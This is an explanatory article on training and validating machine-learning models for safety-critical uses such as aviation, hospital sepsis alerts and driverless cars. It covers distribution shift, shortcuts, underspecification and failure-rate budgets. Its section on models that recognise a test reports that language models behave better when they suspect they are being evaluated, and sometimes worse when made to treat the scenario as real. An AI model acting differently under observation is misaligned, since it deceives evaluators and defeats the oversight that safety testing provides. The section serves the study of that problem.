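# Robust training and validation of AI models in safety-critical settings

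## Safety-critical AI and what validation means

A system is safety-critical when a failure or a wrong output can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Aircraft flight controls, reactor shutdown systems and radiotherapy machines are long-standing examples. Developers now also build machine learning into such systems. The behaviour of machine learning software comes from fitting a mathematical model to data rather than from rules a programmer writes. Robust training aims to produce a model that still performs acceptably when its inputs and conditions vary. Validation means showing that the finished system does what it needs to do in actual use.

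In this field, a system counts as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates for that use, even if some risk remains. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. The tolerated level can be very low. By the airline industry's figures for 2022, which the report cites, a person who took one jet flight every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

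Three systems show the range of the problem.

The first is a neural network for collision avoidance. ACAS X is an airborne system that gives pilots instructions, such as to climb or descend, when two aircraft are in danger of colliding. It relies on tables of advice that engineers computed in advance. These tables are hard to store on certified aircraft hardware, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce them in less memory. The compression loses some information, so others have proposed a hybrid design, called Safety Net, to save memory while still guaranteeing correct data.

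A hospital risk model uses vital signs, laboratory results and other entries from a patient's record to estimate the probability of a dangerous condition such as sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When the model issues an alert, staff decide what to do. A missed case can delay treatment, and frequent false alarms take staff attention away from other patients.

A driverless car uses many learned components to detect objects in camera, radar and laser data, classify them and predict where they will move. At Level 4 automation, the car drives without human intervention under predefined conditions. Even under those conditions, city streets are what the National Academies committee calls an open world, where the car will eventually meet an object or vehicle that nobody modelled.

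These systems differ in how easily a tester can know the right answer. For the collision network, the tester can look it up in the original table. The hospital learns only later what happened to each patient, and treatment may have changed the outcome. For the car, people can label the objects in an image, but nobody has a complete list of the situations the car will face.

### Fitting a model and testing it

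A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, which engineers call parameters or, in a neural network, weights. In supervised learning, developers collect examples that pair an input x with the correct answer y, known as the label. A loss function ℓ measures how far the model's output f(x; θ) lies from the label, where θ stands for all the weights together. Training is a search for weights that make the average loss over the n training examples small:

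L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The search usually starts from random weights. The training program works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes the changes, and repeats many thousands of times. For the hospital model, x is a patient's record up to some hour and y is whether sepsis followed. The loss is large when the model gave a low probability to a patient who later developed sepsis.

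Even zero loss on the training data doesn't guarantee low loss on new data, because a model with enough weights can fit the peculiarities of its training examples. Some theorems bound the loss on new data, but the National Academies committee points out that they rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice.

Developers split their data into three sets. They fit the model's weights on the training set and use the tuning set to choose between versions of the model, such as a larger and a smaller network. They keep the test set out of training and tuning, and use it to estimate the final model's performance. Most machine-learning texts call the tuning set the "validation set", which is confusing because engineers don't use "validation" to mean choosing between versions.

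The tuning set cannot also serve as the test set, because the best of many scores is likely to be partly luck. Suppose a team trains 100 versions of a model, each with a true error rate of 5 percent, and scores each on 1,000 cases. If the versions err independently, the best one will show an error rate of about 3.3 percent. Unless the team tests that version on fresh data, it will report about 3.3 percent for a model whose true error rate is 5 percent.

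Even with a clean test set, a test score only estimates average performance on cases drawn the same way as the test cases. In an invented example, a pedestrian detector misses 1 percent of pedestrians in ordinary scenes and 40 percent at night in heavy rain. If rainy nights make up 1 percent of the test set, the overall miss rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 1.4 percent. If the same detector is used in a place where rainy nights make up 20 percent of cases, its miss rate rises to 8.8 percent. A larger test set from the original setting would only make the estimate of 1.4 percent more precise.

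Distribution shift is any difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data the model receives in use. It has several types and causes. According to the National Academies committee, developers frequently train a medical imaging system at a university hospital and then install it at a hospital with a very different mix of patients.

### Verification and validation

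Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, while validation checks that it does what it needs to do in the conditions where it is actually used. The National Academies committee summarizes the difference as building the system correctly versus building the right system.

A system can pass verification and fail validation. If the collision-avoidance tables rested on a wrong assumption about how quickly pilots react, a network that reproduced every entry would pass verification and still give bad advice. A hospital model could likewise meet a requirement to flag 80 percent of sepsis cases but help nobody, because its alerts arrive after doctors have begun treatment. Verification would not expose either fault, because both are in the requirements themselves.

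A test-set score counts towards verification when the requirement states an error rate on specified data. It can also count towards validation, but only as far as the test cases resemble those in actual use, and that resemblance needs separate evidence.

Both checks also require stating the conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work, for example dry motorways in daylight. Robustness means keeping acceptable performance under a stated set of changes to inputs or conditions. A claim that a model is "robust" can be tested only if those changes are specified.

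### Why conventional software assurance does not transfer

Safety engineers have long organised their work as a V. They work down the left arm by breaking the system's requirements into smaller ones, then into a design, then into code. They then work up the right arm, testing each level against the matching level on the left. Under the aviation software standard DO-178C, they trace requirements to the code that implements them and measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that the tests have run. These checks reveal code with no requirement behind it and branches that no test has reached.

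Neural networks take away both signals. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics company, observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret individual weights, so nobody can trace a requirement directly to the part of the network that fulfils it. A reviewer could not, for example, point to the weights that implement "climb if the other aircraft is below". Structural coverage also becomes uninformative, because every neuron takes some part in processing every input and a single test case can therefore produce 100 percent coverage.

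The National Academies committee writes that the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples, and that it will always be incomplete because no one can collect every possible combination of inputs. Safety then depends on assuming that the model is smooth, meaning that for an input between two training examples, it should give an answer between their labels. Some learning algorithms do not reliably behave that way. If the examples contain no rainy nights, the specification does not cover them, and a reviewer will not find that gap by reading the weights.

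The older methods still apply to the ordinary software and hardware around the model, and regulators have begun to fit learned components into them. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a compact neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The US Federal Aviation Administration and the company agreed, within the existing approval process, on what evidence would show compliance. But the company chose this function because errors would have little effect, since the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. The case is good evidence that the existing process can accept new kinds of proof, but we can conclude little from it about networks whose errors could bring down an aircraft.

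The collision-avoidance network is also a partial exception, because although its weights are as hard to interpret as any other network's, engineers can compare its outputs with the table it replaces. The hospital model and the car have no such reference.

### Average accuracy and worst-case safety

Machine-learning researchers and safety engineers also mean different things by good performance. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports on a webinar in which Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the National Academies committee, explained the difference. Researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, above all where a machine could strike a pedestrian or a worker.

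The National Academies committee notes that an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, whereas safety standards allow for critical subsystems with failure rates below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. It calls this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

The comparison is loose because the ImageNet figure counts errors per image, while engineers usually state a critical subsystem's failure rate per hour of operation. A car that misreads one video frame gets another a fraction of a second later, so an error in one frame need not cause the car to fail. But errors tend to persist across successive frames. A detector that misses a pedestrian in fog will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next frame, so extra frames give less protection than they would if the errors were independent. The committee's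 conclusion is still hard to dispute as a judgement about orders of magnitude.

Ordinary training pushes the model in the wrong direction, which matters more than the size of the gap. It minimises average error, in which rare cases carry little weight. In the pedestrian example, halving the miss rate in ordinary scenes from 1 percent to 0.5 percent lowers the overall rate by about 0.5 percentage points. Cutting the miss rate on rainy nights from 40 percent to 10 percent lowers it by 0.3 percentage points. If the model cannot do both, minimising the average favours the first, though most people would say the second matters more for safety.

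A National Academies committee recommends dividing a system's operating conditions into scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where errors would do more harm. Developers can then collect data and weight the training loss to meet those targets. The committee also expects learned components to keep making mistakes, so the rest of the system has to compensate for them, for instance by slowing a car when the model's uncertainty is high.

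A worst case can be defined only within limits, and the two professions again differ in how they treat those limits. Frueh reports Pappas as saying that safety engineers restrict the domain until they can reach the required performance, whereas machine-learning researchers want a model that generalises across all environments. An operational design domain (ODD) is the kind of restriction safety engineers use. It makes the system somewhat less useful but gives engineers a claim they can test.

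### The order of the work

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out one of the more detailed sequences for this work in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. EASA adapts the V-shaped development process into a W, which covers the steps from requirements to final verification. The W comes from a 2020 project on neural networks, and EASA's follow-up report, *CoDANN II* (2021), names each step.

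The first half of the W produces a trained model. Engineers start from the requirements of the whole system and identify which apply to the learned component, including the conditions in which it must operate. In the data management stage, they collect, label and prepare the data, divide it into training, tuning and test sets, and check that it is accurate, complete and representative of those conditions. They then plan the learning process, train the model and verify it.

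The second half is needed because developers train the model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on the much more limited hardware of an aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that differences between the two environments can introduce subtle discrepancies. Engineers therefore implement the model on its target hardware, verify it again there and integrate it with the rest of the system. An independent check of the data and the learning follows. Finally, they return to the requirements they started with, first those for the learned component and then those for the surrounding system.

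In practice the process is iterative, and poor verification results may lead the team to collect more data or narrow the operating conditions. All parts of the system that do not use machine learning still follow the ordinary V-model in parallel.

EASA's W-shaped process is still guidance, not law, and the 2024 version applies only to models that developers freeze before approval. EASA (2026) has since released a third version for comment, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and more autonomous systems. The agency has also proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act.

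Developers of a hospital model or a driverless car can follow much the same order without the diagram: set the limits and the acceptable failure rate, build the data, train, test, try the system in its new setting, then release it. The work continues after release because some assumptions behind the tests can't be checked earlier. For example, a car's detector for unfamiliar objects can be tested only on objects its testers have thought of, and the National Academies committee notes that nobody can determine before deployment whether those objects resemble the ones the car will encounter.

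## Why a good test result can fail to carry over to another setting

A test score measures a model's performance in one setting. The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination of input x and correct answer y occurs in that setting, and P′(x, y) describes the same for the place where people will use the model. Testing estimates the average loss under P, but safety depends on the losses under P′. The National Academies committee notes that traditional learning algorithms and theory assume the two distributions are the same.

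How much a model's performance drops depends on what changes between settings and on what the model learned. The score under P may also overstate how well the model performs under P itself.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

The joint distribution splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each answer is for a given input. P(y) is how common each answer is, and P(x | y) is how likely each input is for a given answer. Researchers classify shifts by which of these changes.

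In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. A wildlife camera at a new site photographs animals from another angle and in other light, but a picture of a zebra should still be labelled "zebra". A model that had learned P(y | x) perfectly would still make the best possible predictions. Real models only approximate it, usually best where they had many training examples, so accuracy tends to fall when rare inputs become common. This happens to the pedestrian detector when it moves to a rainier place. Testers who know the new input distribution P′(x) can correct their estimate by weighting each test case by P′(x)/P(x), but weighting can't help if the test set contains no rainy nights.

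In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, a disease becomes rarer or more common, but the patients who have it look as they did before. The model's sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease who trigger an alarm) and specificity (the share of patients without it who trigger none) then stay fixed, but the share of alarms that are correct changes.

Take a sepsis model with a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent, on a ward where 20 percent of patients develop sepsis. Among 1,000 patients, it flags 180 of the 200 with sepsis and 80 of the 800 without it, so 180 of 260 alarms, or 69 percent, are right. On a ward where 2 percent develop sepsis, it flags 18 of 20 and 98 of 980. Only 18 of 116 alarms, about 16 percent, are right. If π is the prevalence (the share of patients who have the condition), the general formula is:

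share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

The model's displayed probabilities also need correcting. Under pure label shift, each patient's odds of sepsis change by the same factor as the population's odds. A patient with a 50 percent risk on the first ward would have a risk of about 7.5 percent on the second with the same record.

When a disease is rarer in a new setting, a much smaller share of a model's alarms can be correct. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from US hospital systems and tested them within and across those systems. Radiology reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of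 Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The team set the alarm threshold separately for each test set so that the network caught 95 percent of cases. For a network trained at Mount Sinai, 48 percent of alarms were correct at Mount Sinai and 1.4 percent at the NIH. The difference in prevalence explains nearly all of this drop. Even if specificity had stayed at its Mount Sinai value of 43 percent, only about 2 percent of alarms at the NIH would have been correct. But specificity also fell, to under 18 percent, which a difference in prevalence alone cannot explain.

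In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. If engineers revised the collision-avoidance tables, a network trained on the old tables would give outdated advice for encounters that look the same as before. The X-ray data probably contain some concept shift too. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospital systems applied, so identical images could carry different labels. Concept shift is hard to notice in use because the inputs may look normal, and only fresh labels show the change.

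Moving a model to a new setting rarely changes the data in only one way. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas every X-ray from the third system, in Indiana, came from an outpatient. The mix of images, the rate of disease and the labelling standard all differed.

### Shortcuts

Even with good data, a model can also learn a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes this by splitting the input into core features c and spurious features s. If P and P′ are the distributions in the two settings, the core features keep the same relationship to the label, so P(c | y) = P′(c | y), while the relationship between the spurious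 features and the label changes, so P(s | y) ≠ P′(s | y). Nothing in ordinary training favors c over s, since both reduce the training loss.

In the X-ray study, the network used the hospital an image came from as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. Zech and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

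The 0.931 was misleading even for the hospitals the network was trained on. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The pooled score was higher because many of the pairs used to compute it compare a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia to an NIH patient without it, and a model can rank such a pair correctly from the hospital alone. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

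The network could have identified the hospital from the image. A second network, trained to classify images by source, was right for more than 99.9 percent of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It used the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the source, so cropping out the tokens would not have removed the shortcut.

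To show that the networks used this information, the team built five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. Overall prevalence was 5 percent in every cohort, and only the split of cases between the two systems varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
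| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Training on the balanced cohort produced the lowest score on data from the training hospitals and the highest on outside data. Because the team set the prevalences itself, this is much stronger evidence than a simple comparison of hospitals. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is consistent.

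Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, describe the same mechanism for text and call it provenance shift. If z is the source of a record and s stands for features that carry no direct information about the label, a model can still use s to predict the label:

P(y | s) = Σ P(y | z) P(z | s), summed over the sources z

A model's prediction can depend on its guess about where a record came from and on the rate of the condition at that source. The guess may stay accurate after release even though the rate can change. In one example, a hospital selects clinical notes that are likely to mention substance abuse and supplies them for training. When the hospital later sends its ordinary notes, the model still recognises their source and overestimates substance abuse in them.

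Testing at another hospital catches a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Zech and colleagues point out that many X-rays of a collapsed lung show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A model that detects tubes could score well in every hospital that treats the condition, yet miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Developers can design training data to break a correlation they anticipate, but the 99.9 percent result suggests they would have to anticipate many.

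### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models trained on the same data can learn different shortcuts, which makes shortcuts harder to manage. They call a training process underspecified when it can return many different models with nearly the same loss on held-out data from the training distribution. Developers cannot tell these models apart by their test scores, so arbitrary details, such as the random starting weights, determine which one they get.

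Underspecification differs from a conflict in the data between scoring well and behaving as intended. The paper cites a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks carried real information about the doctor's judgement, so the best-scoring model had to use them, and retraining would produce the same fault. Under underspecification, a model without the fault may exist in F* with an equally good score, but nothing in training selects it.

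The team trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance details. On the ordinary test set, accuracy averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The team then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, accuracy averaged 19.7 percent, and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. The copies that did best on the ordinary test did not reliably do best on the pixelated images.

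Pixelation lowered the average copy's accuracy by 56 points, far more than the copies differed from one another. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the standard deviation in accuracy across copies was only 0.2 points. The choice of seed therefore made little difference to average accuracy on natural photographs, but it made more difference to which photographs a copy got wrong. Two copies gave different answers for about 25 percent of ImageNet images in the categories that ObjectNet shares, and for 51 percent of ObjectNet images.

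A medical test in the same paper is closer to a safety-critical use. The team trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random initialisation. The versions' AUCs varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two versions gave almost equally reliable probabilities for each of the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed clearly for the fifth. The new-camera set had only 287 images, though a statistical test suggested that its size did not explain the extra variation.

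A stress test therefore gives evidence only about the particular weights that developers tested. If a company retrains its retina model from a new seed and gets the same test score, it still does not know whether the new version works on the fifth camera.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test

The hospitals in the X-ray study differed in obvious ways, but accuracy can also fall when the new data closely resemble the old. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to make a new test set as similar as possible to the original. They collected 10,000 new images from the same website, restricted to a similar upload period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. Every classifier they tested was less accurate on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from about 83 to 72 percent. The drop in top-five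 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct when any of the model's top five guesses is right, was equivalent to about five years of progress at the time.

Let S and S′ be the old and new test sets, D and D′ the distributions behind them, and L the error rate. The team split the difference between the two scores into three gaps:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The difference between a model's accuracy on the original test set and on a new one has three parts. The first is the adaptivity gap, the error that builds up when researchers tune their models against the same test images for years. The second is the difference between the distributions the two sets are drawn from. The third is sampling error in the new set, which with 10,000 images is about one percentage point either way, too small to matter.

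Each point of accuracy gained on the old set came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models barely changed. This is evidence against the adaptivity gap, which many people would have blamed for the drop in accuracy. If it were the cause, later models should have lost the most, because they came after more rounds of tuning. The team concluded that the new images were slightly harder, despite the care it had taken.

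*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that much of the drop came from how the team had chosen images. The team had matched old and new images by selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that a picture fits its label. With few workers this estimate is noisy, and matching on it let in images that were harder than they appeared. When Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again and corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The result is therefore weak evidence that image classifiers are fragile. It is better evidence that a small, unnoticed difference in how people select test cases can move a score by several points, which also applies to a safety team that assembles its own test set.

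### When accuracy in one setting predicts accuracy in another

This stable ranking turned out to be common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy in distribution (on new data from the training setting) and out of distribution (on data from another setting). They passed each accuracy through the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. Plotted against each other, the transformed accuracies fell close to a straight line. For ImageNet and its rebuilt version, the line explained 99.6 percent of the variation between models. For satellite photographs from later years, it explained 98.4 percent, even though the team scored each model on the region of the world where it was least accurate.

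Older theory did not predict such regularity. It gives bounds of the form |accuracy under P − accuracy under P′| ≤ d(P, P′), where d is a distance between the distributions, from 0 to 1. For the X-rays, the accuracy of the network that identified the hospital implies a distance above 0.99, so the bound allows almost any fall in accuracy.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line can arise. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and that the inputs in each form a round cloud of points with spread σ, centred at +μ and −μ. A linear classifier with weight vector θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)). In the new setting, the centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes γσ. With thousands of input dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to θ, so the term with Δ almost vanishes. What remains is:

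Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

With α/γ = 0.7, every model loses accuracy in the new setting, but more accurate models stay ahead. For example, a model with 95 percent accuracy in the original setting gets about 87 percent in the new one, and a model with 99 percent gets about 95 percent.

The derivation requires the shift to be unrelated to what the model learned. A shortcut can violate that condition, because the features that change are the ones the model relies on. Miller and colleagues tested tumour detection on tissue slides from a hospital outside the training data, and found no clear linear relationship between accuracy there and accuracy on slides from the training hospitals. Models that scored 95 percent on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent at the new one. The slides differed mainly in how the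 hospitals stained and photographed them. Accuracy still varied widely after the researchers averaged each model's results over ten training runs, so random differences between runs cannot fully explain the variation.

Two later papers argue that the linear relationship between accuracy in the original setting and accuracy in a new one looked more universal than it is because of the models and data chosen. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* reports real-world cases where higher accuracy in the original setting went with lower accuracy in the new one, and argues that earlier studies missed them because of their methods. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, and shows that the linear relationship disappears under those conditions.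 Most of the popular benchmarks it audits still show the relationship, which suggests that they do not test for that reliance.

A strong overall correlation between accuracy in the old and new settings can also hide a negative correlation in a large subset of cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 networks on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. Accuracy on the original collections had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on all 71,433 new X-rays. The team then used an optimisation algorithm to search for a subset with the lowest possible correlation. On one subset of 55,000 X-rays, 77 percent of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so networks that were more accurate on the original collections tended to be less accurate on this subset.

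Both figures can be true at once. Suppose one network is 2 points worse than another on 77 percent of patients and 10 points better on the rest. Its average is then about 0.8 points higher, and a hospital that compares averages will choose it.

Because an algorithm built to find a negative correlation will find one, the team chose the X-rays with one group of networks and measured the correlation with another, which included networks of a different design. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and almost disappeared in the X-rays that networks most often got wrong, so difficult images alone don't explain the effect. In a collection of drawings and photographs, the algorithm found a clear reversal in only about 6 percent of the images. The reversals therefore look real but depend on the data.

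Using them is harder because a hospital cannot easily tell in advance which of its patients belong to the affected 77 percent. One category of lung lining conditions was only slightly more common in the subset (68 percent) than overall (61 percent).

The line relating models' accuracy in the original setting to their accuracy in a new one is also useless when all the candidate models have similar accuracy in the original setting. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) examines models that classify blood cells from microscope images. Their accuracy in the original setting ranged from 0.98 to 0.997, which was too little spread to fit a line. Developers of safety-critical systems will often have this problem, since they normally discard weak models early.

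One result from language models is more favourable. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), a model's score on a task explained 92.4 percent of the variation in how consistently it answered differently worded versions of the same question. The paper suggests that robustness may therefore need less attention as scores approach the maximum. That may be reasonable for changes of wording, which keep the correct answer the same and usually preserve the useful features. But the hospital data show that a good test result can fail to carry over when those features change.

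Even a reliable line saves less work than it seems to, because fitting it requires labelled data from the new setting, and a hospital that has such data can test its chosen model directly. Researchers have developed methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data instead. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared a range of these methods and found that they fail on groups defined by strong spurious correlations but do much better on groups without such correlations. This means they are least dependable when a hospital would most need a warning.

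### Repeated use of one test set

The adaptivity gap, L(S) − L(D), seems to have been small for ImageNet. That is reassuring about large public test sets for image classification, but many safety-critical test sets are much smaller. The Indiana hospital data, for example, contained 39 pneumonia cases. With so few cases, the best of several scores depends more on luck. If a team tries 20 versions of a model, each with a true sensitivity of 90 percent and independent errors, there is an 84 percent chance that at least one will find 38 or more of the 39 cases, an apparent sensitivity of at least 97 percent.

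The error in the best score grows slowly with the number of versions tested if the team fixes all the versions in advance. For k versions and n test cases, it is at most on the order of √(log k / n). When developers use each score to design the next version, the worst case is closer to √(k/n), because they learn a little about the test cases from every score. This can happen without training on the test set, when a team sees a disappointing result, changes the model and tests again on the same patients.

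Developers train general-purpose models on enormous collections of public data, which may include published test sets, so a model may score well because it has already seen the test data. Salaudeen and colleagues found that models trained on both images and text mostly kept a strong positive correlation on the selected subsets, including 0.94 for chest X-rays. They don't count this as evidence of robustness, partly because the models may already have seen the images.

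The blood-cell paper tested the effect of such exposure by taking a model with no training on blood cells, training it further on images from one scanner, and measuring its performance on several. Performance was measured with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each cell type equal weight. Exposure to a scanner raised the score on that scanner by 0.25 to 0.32. A buyer who tested the model only on that scanner could take a score that reflects familiarity as evidence that the model can handle new equipment.

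### Models that recognise a test

Some general-purpose models also behave differently when the input suggests they are being tested. A large language model's output depends on everything in its prompt, and test prompts often contain clues, such as a well-known question format or an unrealistically tidy scenario. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a language-model benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges. If the score becomes the target, models and developers may specialise in that distribution rather than in the task.

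An evaluation measures how often a model produces harmful outputs during testing. That rate is weak evidence of the rate in real use if the model can distinguish testing from real use and behaves differently as a result. This problem has the structure of a shortcut, with the signs of a test as the spurious feature.

In evaluations from 2025 and 2026, leading language models could often tell test scenarios from real conversations, with accuracy well above chance but not perfect. In some tests, models misbehaved less often when they wrote in their intermediate reasoning that they were probably being evaluated. This correlation doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, because the scenarios that look most artificial may differ in other ways. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers altered a model's reasoning or internal activity to make it treat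 the situation as real, which in some cases made unwanted behaviour more frequent. The size of the effect varied between models and tests. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

This problem hardly arises for the collision-avoidance network, whose inputs are a few numbers about the positions and movements of two aircraft. It would matter for a hospital that used a general-purpose language model to read patient records, especially if the test records were invented. One partial safeguard is to build tests from real records, in the format and software that staff use, so that the input contains fewer clues.

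## Setting the operating limits, the failure target and the evidence required

A test score supports a safety claim only if someone has already stated what the system is for, where it will work and how often it may fail. Developers who decide this after testing can unintentionally choose limits that their model already meets. Safety engineers therefore write down these requirements before training starts, which also helps the team decide what data to collect.

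### From intended use to a tolerable failure rate

The team first writes down the model's intended use, meaning who receives the output and what decision it informs. A hospital team might write that the model estimates, every hour, the probability that an adult on a general ward will develop sepsis within six hours. The team should also list prohibited uses. For example, staff must not apply the model to children or skip routine checks because it has not raised an alert. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, suggests asking every applicant which uses are prohibited.

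The team then does a hazard analysis, working out for each function of the system what would happen if its output were missing, unnecessary, wrong or late.

| Output | Collision-avoidance network | Hospital risk model | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | No instruction as another aircraft closes in | No alert for a patient developing sepsis | No braking for a pedestrian |
| Unnecessary | A needless climb towards a third aircraft | So many false alerts that staff ignore them | Hard braking on a clear road, and a car behind hits it |
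| Wrong | "Descend" when the other aircraft is below | An alert on the wrong patient's record | Steering towards an obstacle |
| Late | Too little time to climb clear | An alert after doctors have begun treatment | Braking too close to the pedestrian to stop |

The team then judges how severe each outcome would be and sets lower tolerable rates for more severe outcomes. For large aeroplanes, regulators' guidance calls for a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a failure that could destroy the aircraft, below 10⁻⁷ for one that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and below 10⁻⁵ for one that significantly reduces safety margins.

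The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from a rough calculation. Historical records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from failures of the aircraft's systems, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them.

Cars and hospital models have no equally well-established scale for the errors of a learned component. Developers usually start from current practice, such as how often human drivers crash on the same roads, or how many sepsis cases staff catch without the model. The target is then only as good as the records of that practice, and many minor crashes are never reported.

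### Giving the model its share

The tolerable rate applies to the whole system, so the team has to decide how much of it to allocate to the model. For example, suppose the developers of a driverless car accept one serious collision per million hours of driving. They identify ten hazards and divide the rate equally among them, so failing to brake for a pedestrian may cause at most 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour. They reserve half of that for faults in the brakes and other hardware, which leaves 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for collisions caused by the model failing to detect a pedestrian.

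Suppose a pedestrian enters the car's path once every ten hours, and the car hits every pedestrian it fails to see. The car may then fail to see at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ / 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ of these pedestrians, or one in 2 million.

A camera model would struggle to meet that target alone, so the developers add an independent monitor, a simple program that brakes whenever a laser scanner detects a solid object close ahead. The car hits a pedestrian only if both miss:

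P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the model misses)

If the monitor catches 99 percent of the pedestrians the model misses, the second term is 0.01, and the model may miss at most one pedestrian in 20,000.

The monitor must catch 99 percent of the pedestrians the model misses, and testing the monitor on its own doesn't measure that. Suppose the monitor misses 50 percent of pedestrians in dense fog and 0.5 percent in other conditions. If 1 percent of all encounters happen in fog, it misses about 1 percent overall and seems to meet its target. But fog also degrades camera images, so the model is more likely to miss pedestrians there too. If 10 percent of the model's misses happen in fog, the monitor misses 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.5%, or about 5.5 percent of them, and the car hits pedestrians more than five times as often as the target allows. If the monitor missed every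 pedestrian the model missed, the model would again have to meet the target of one in 2 million by itself.

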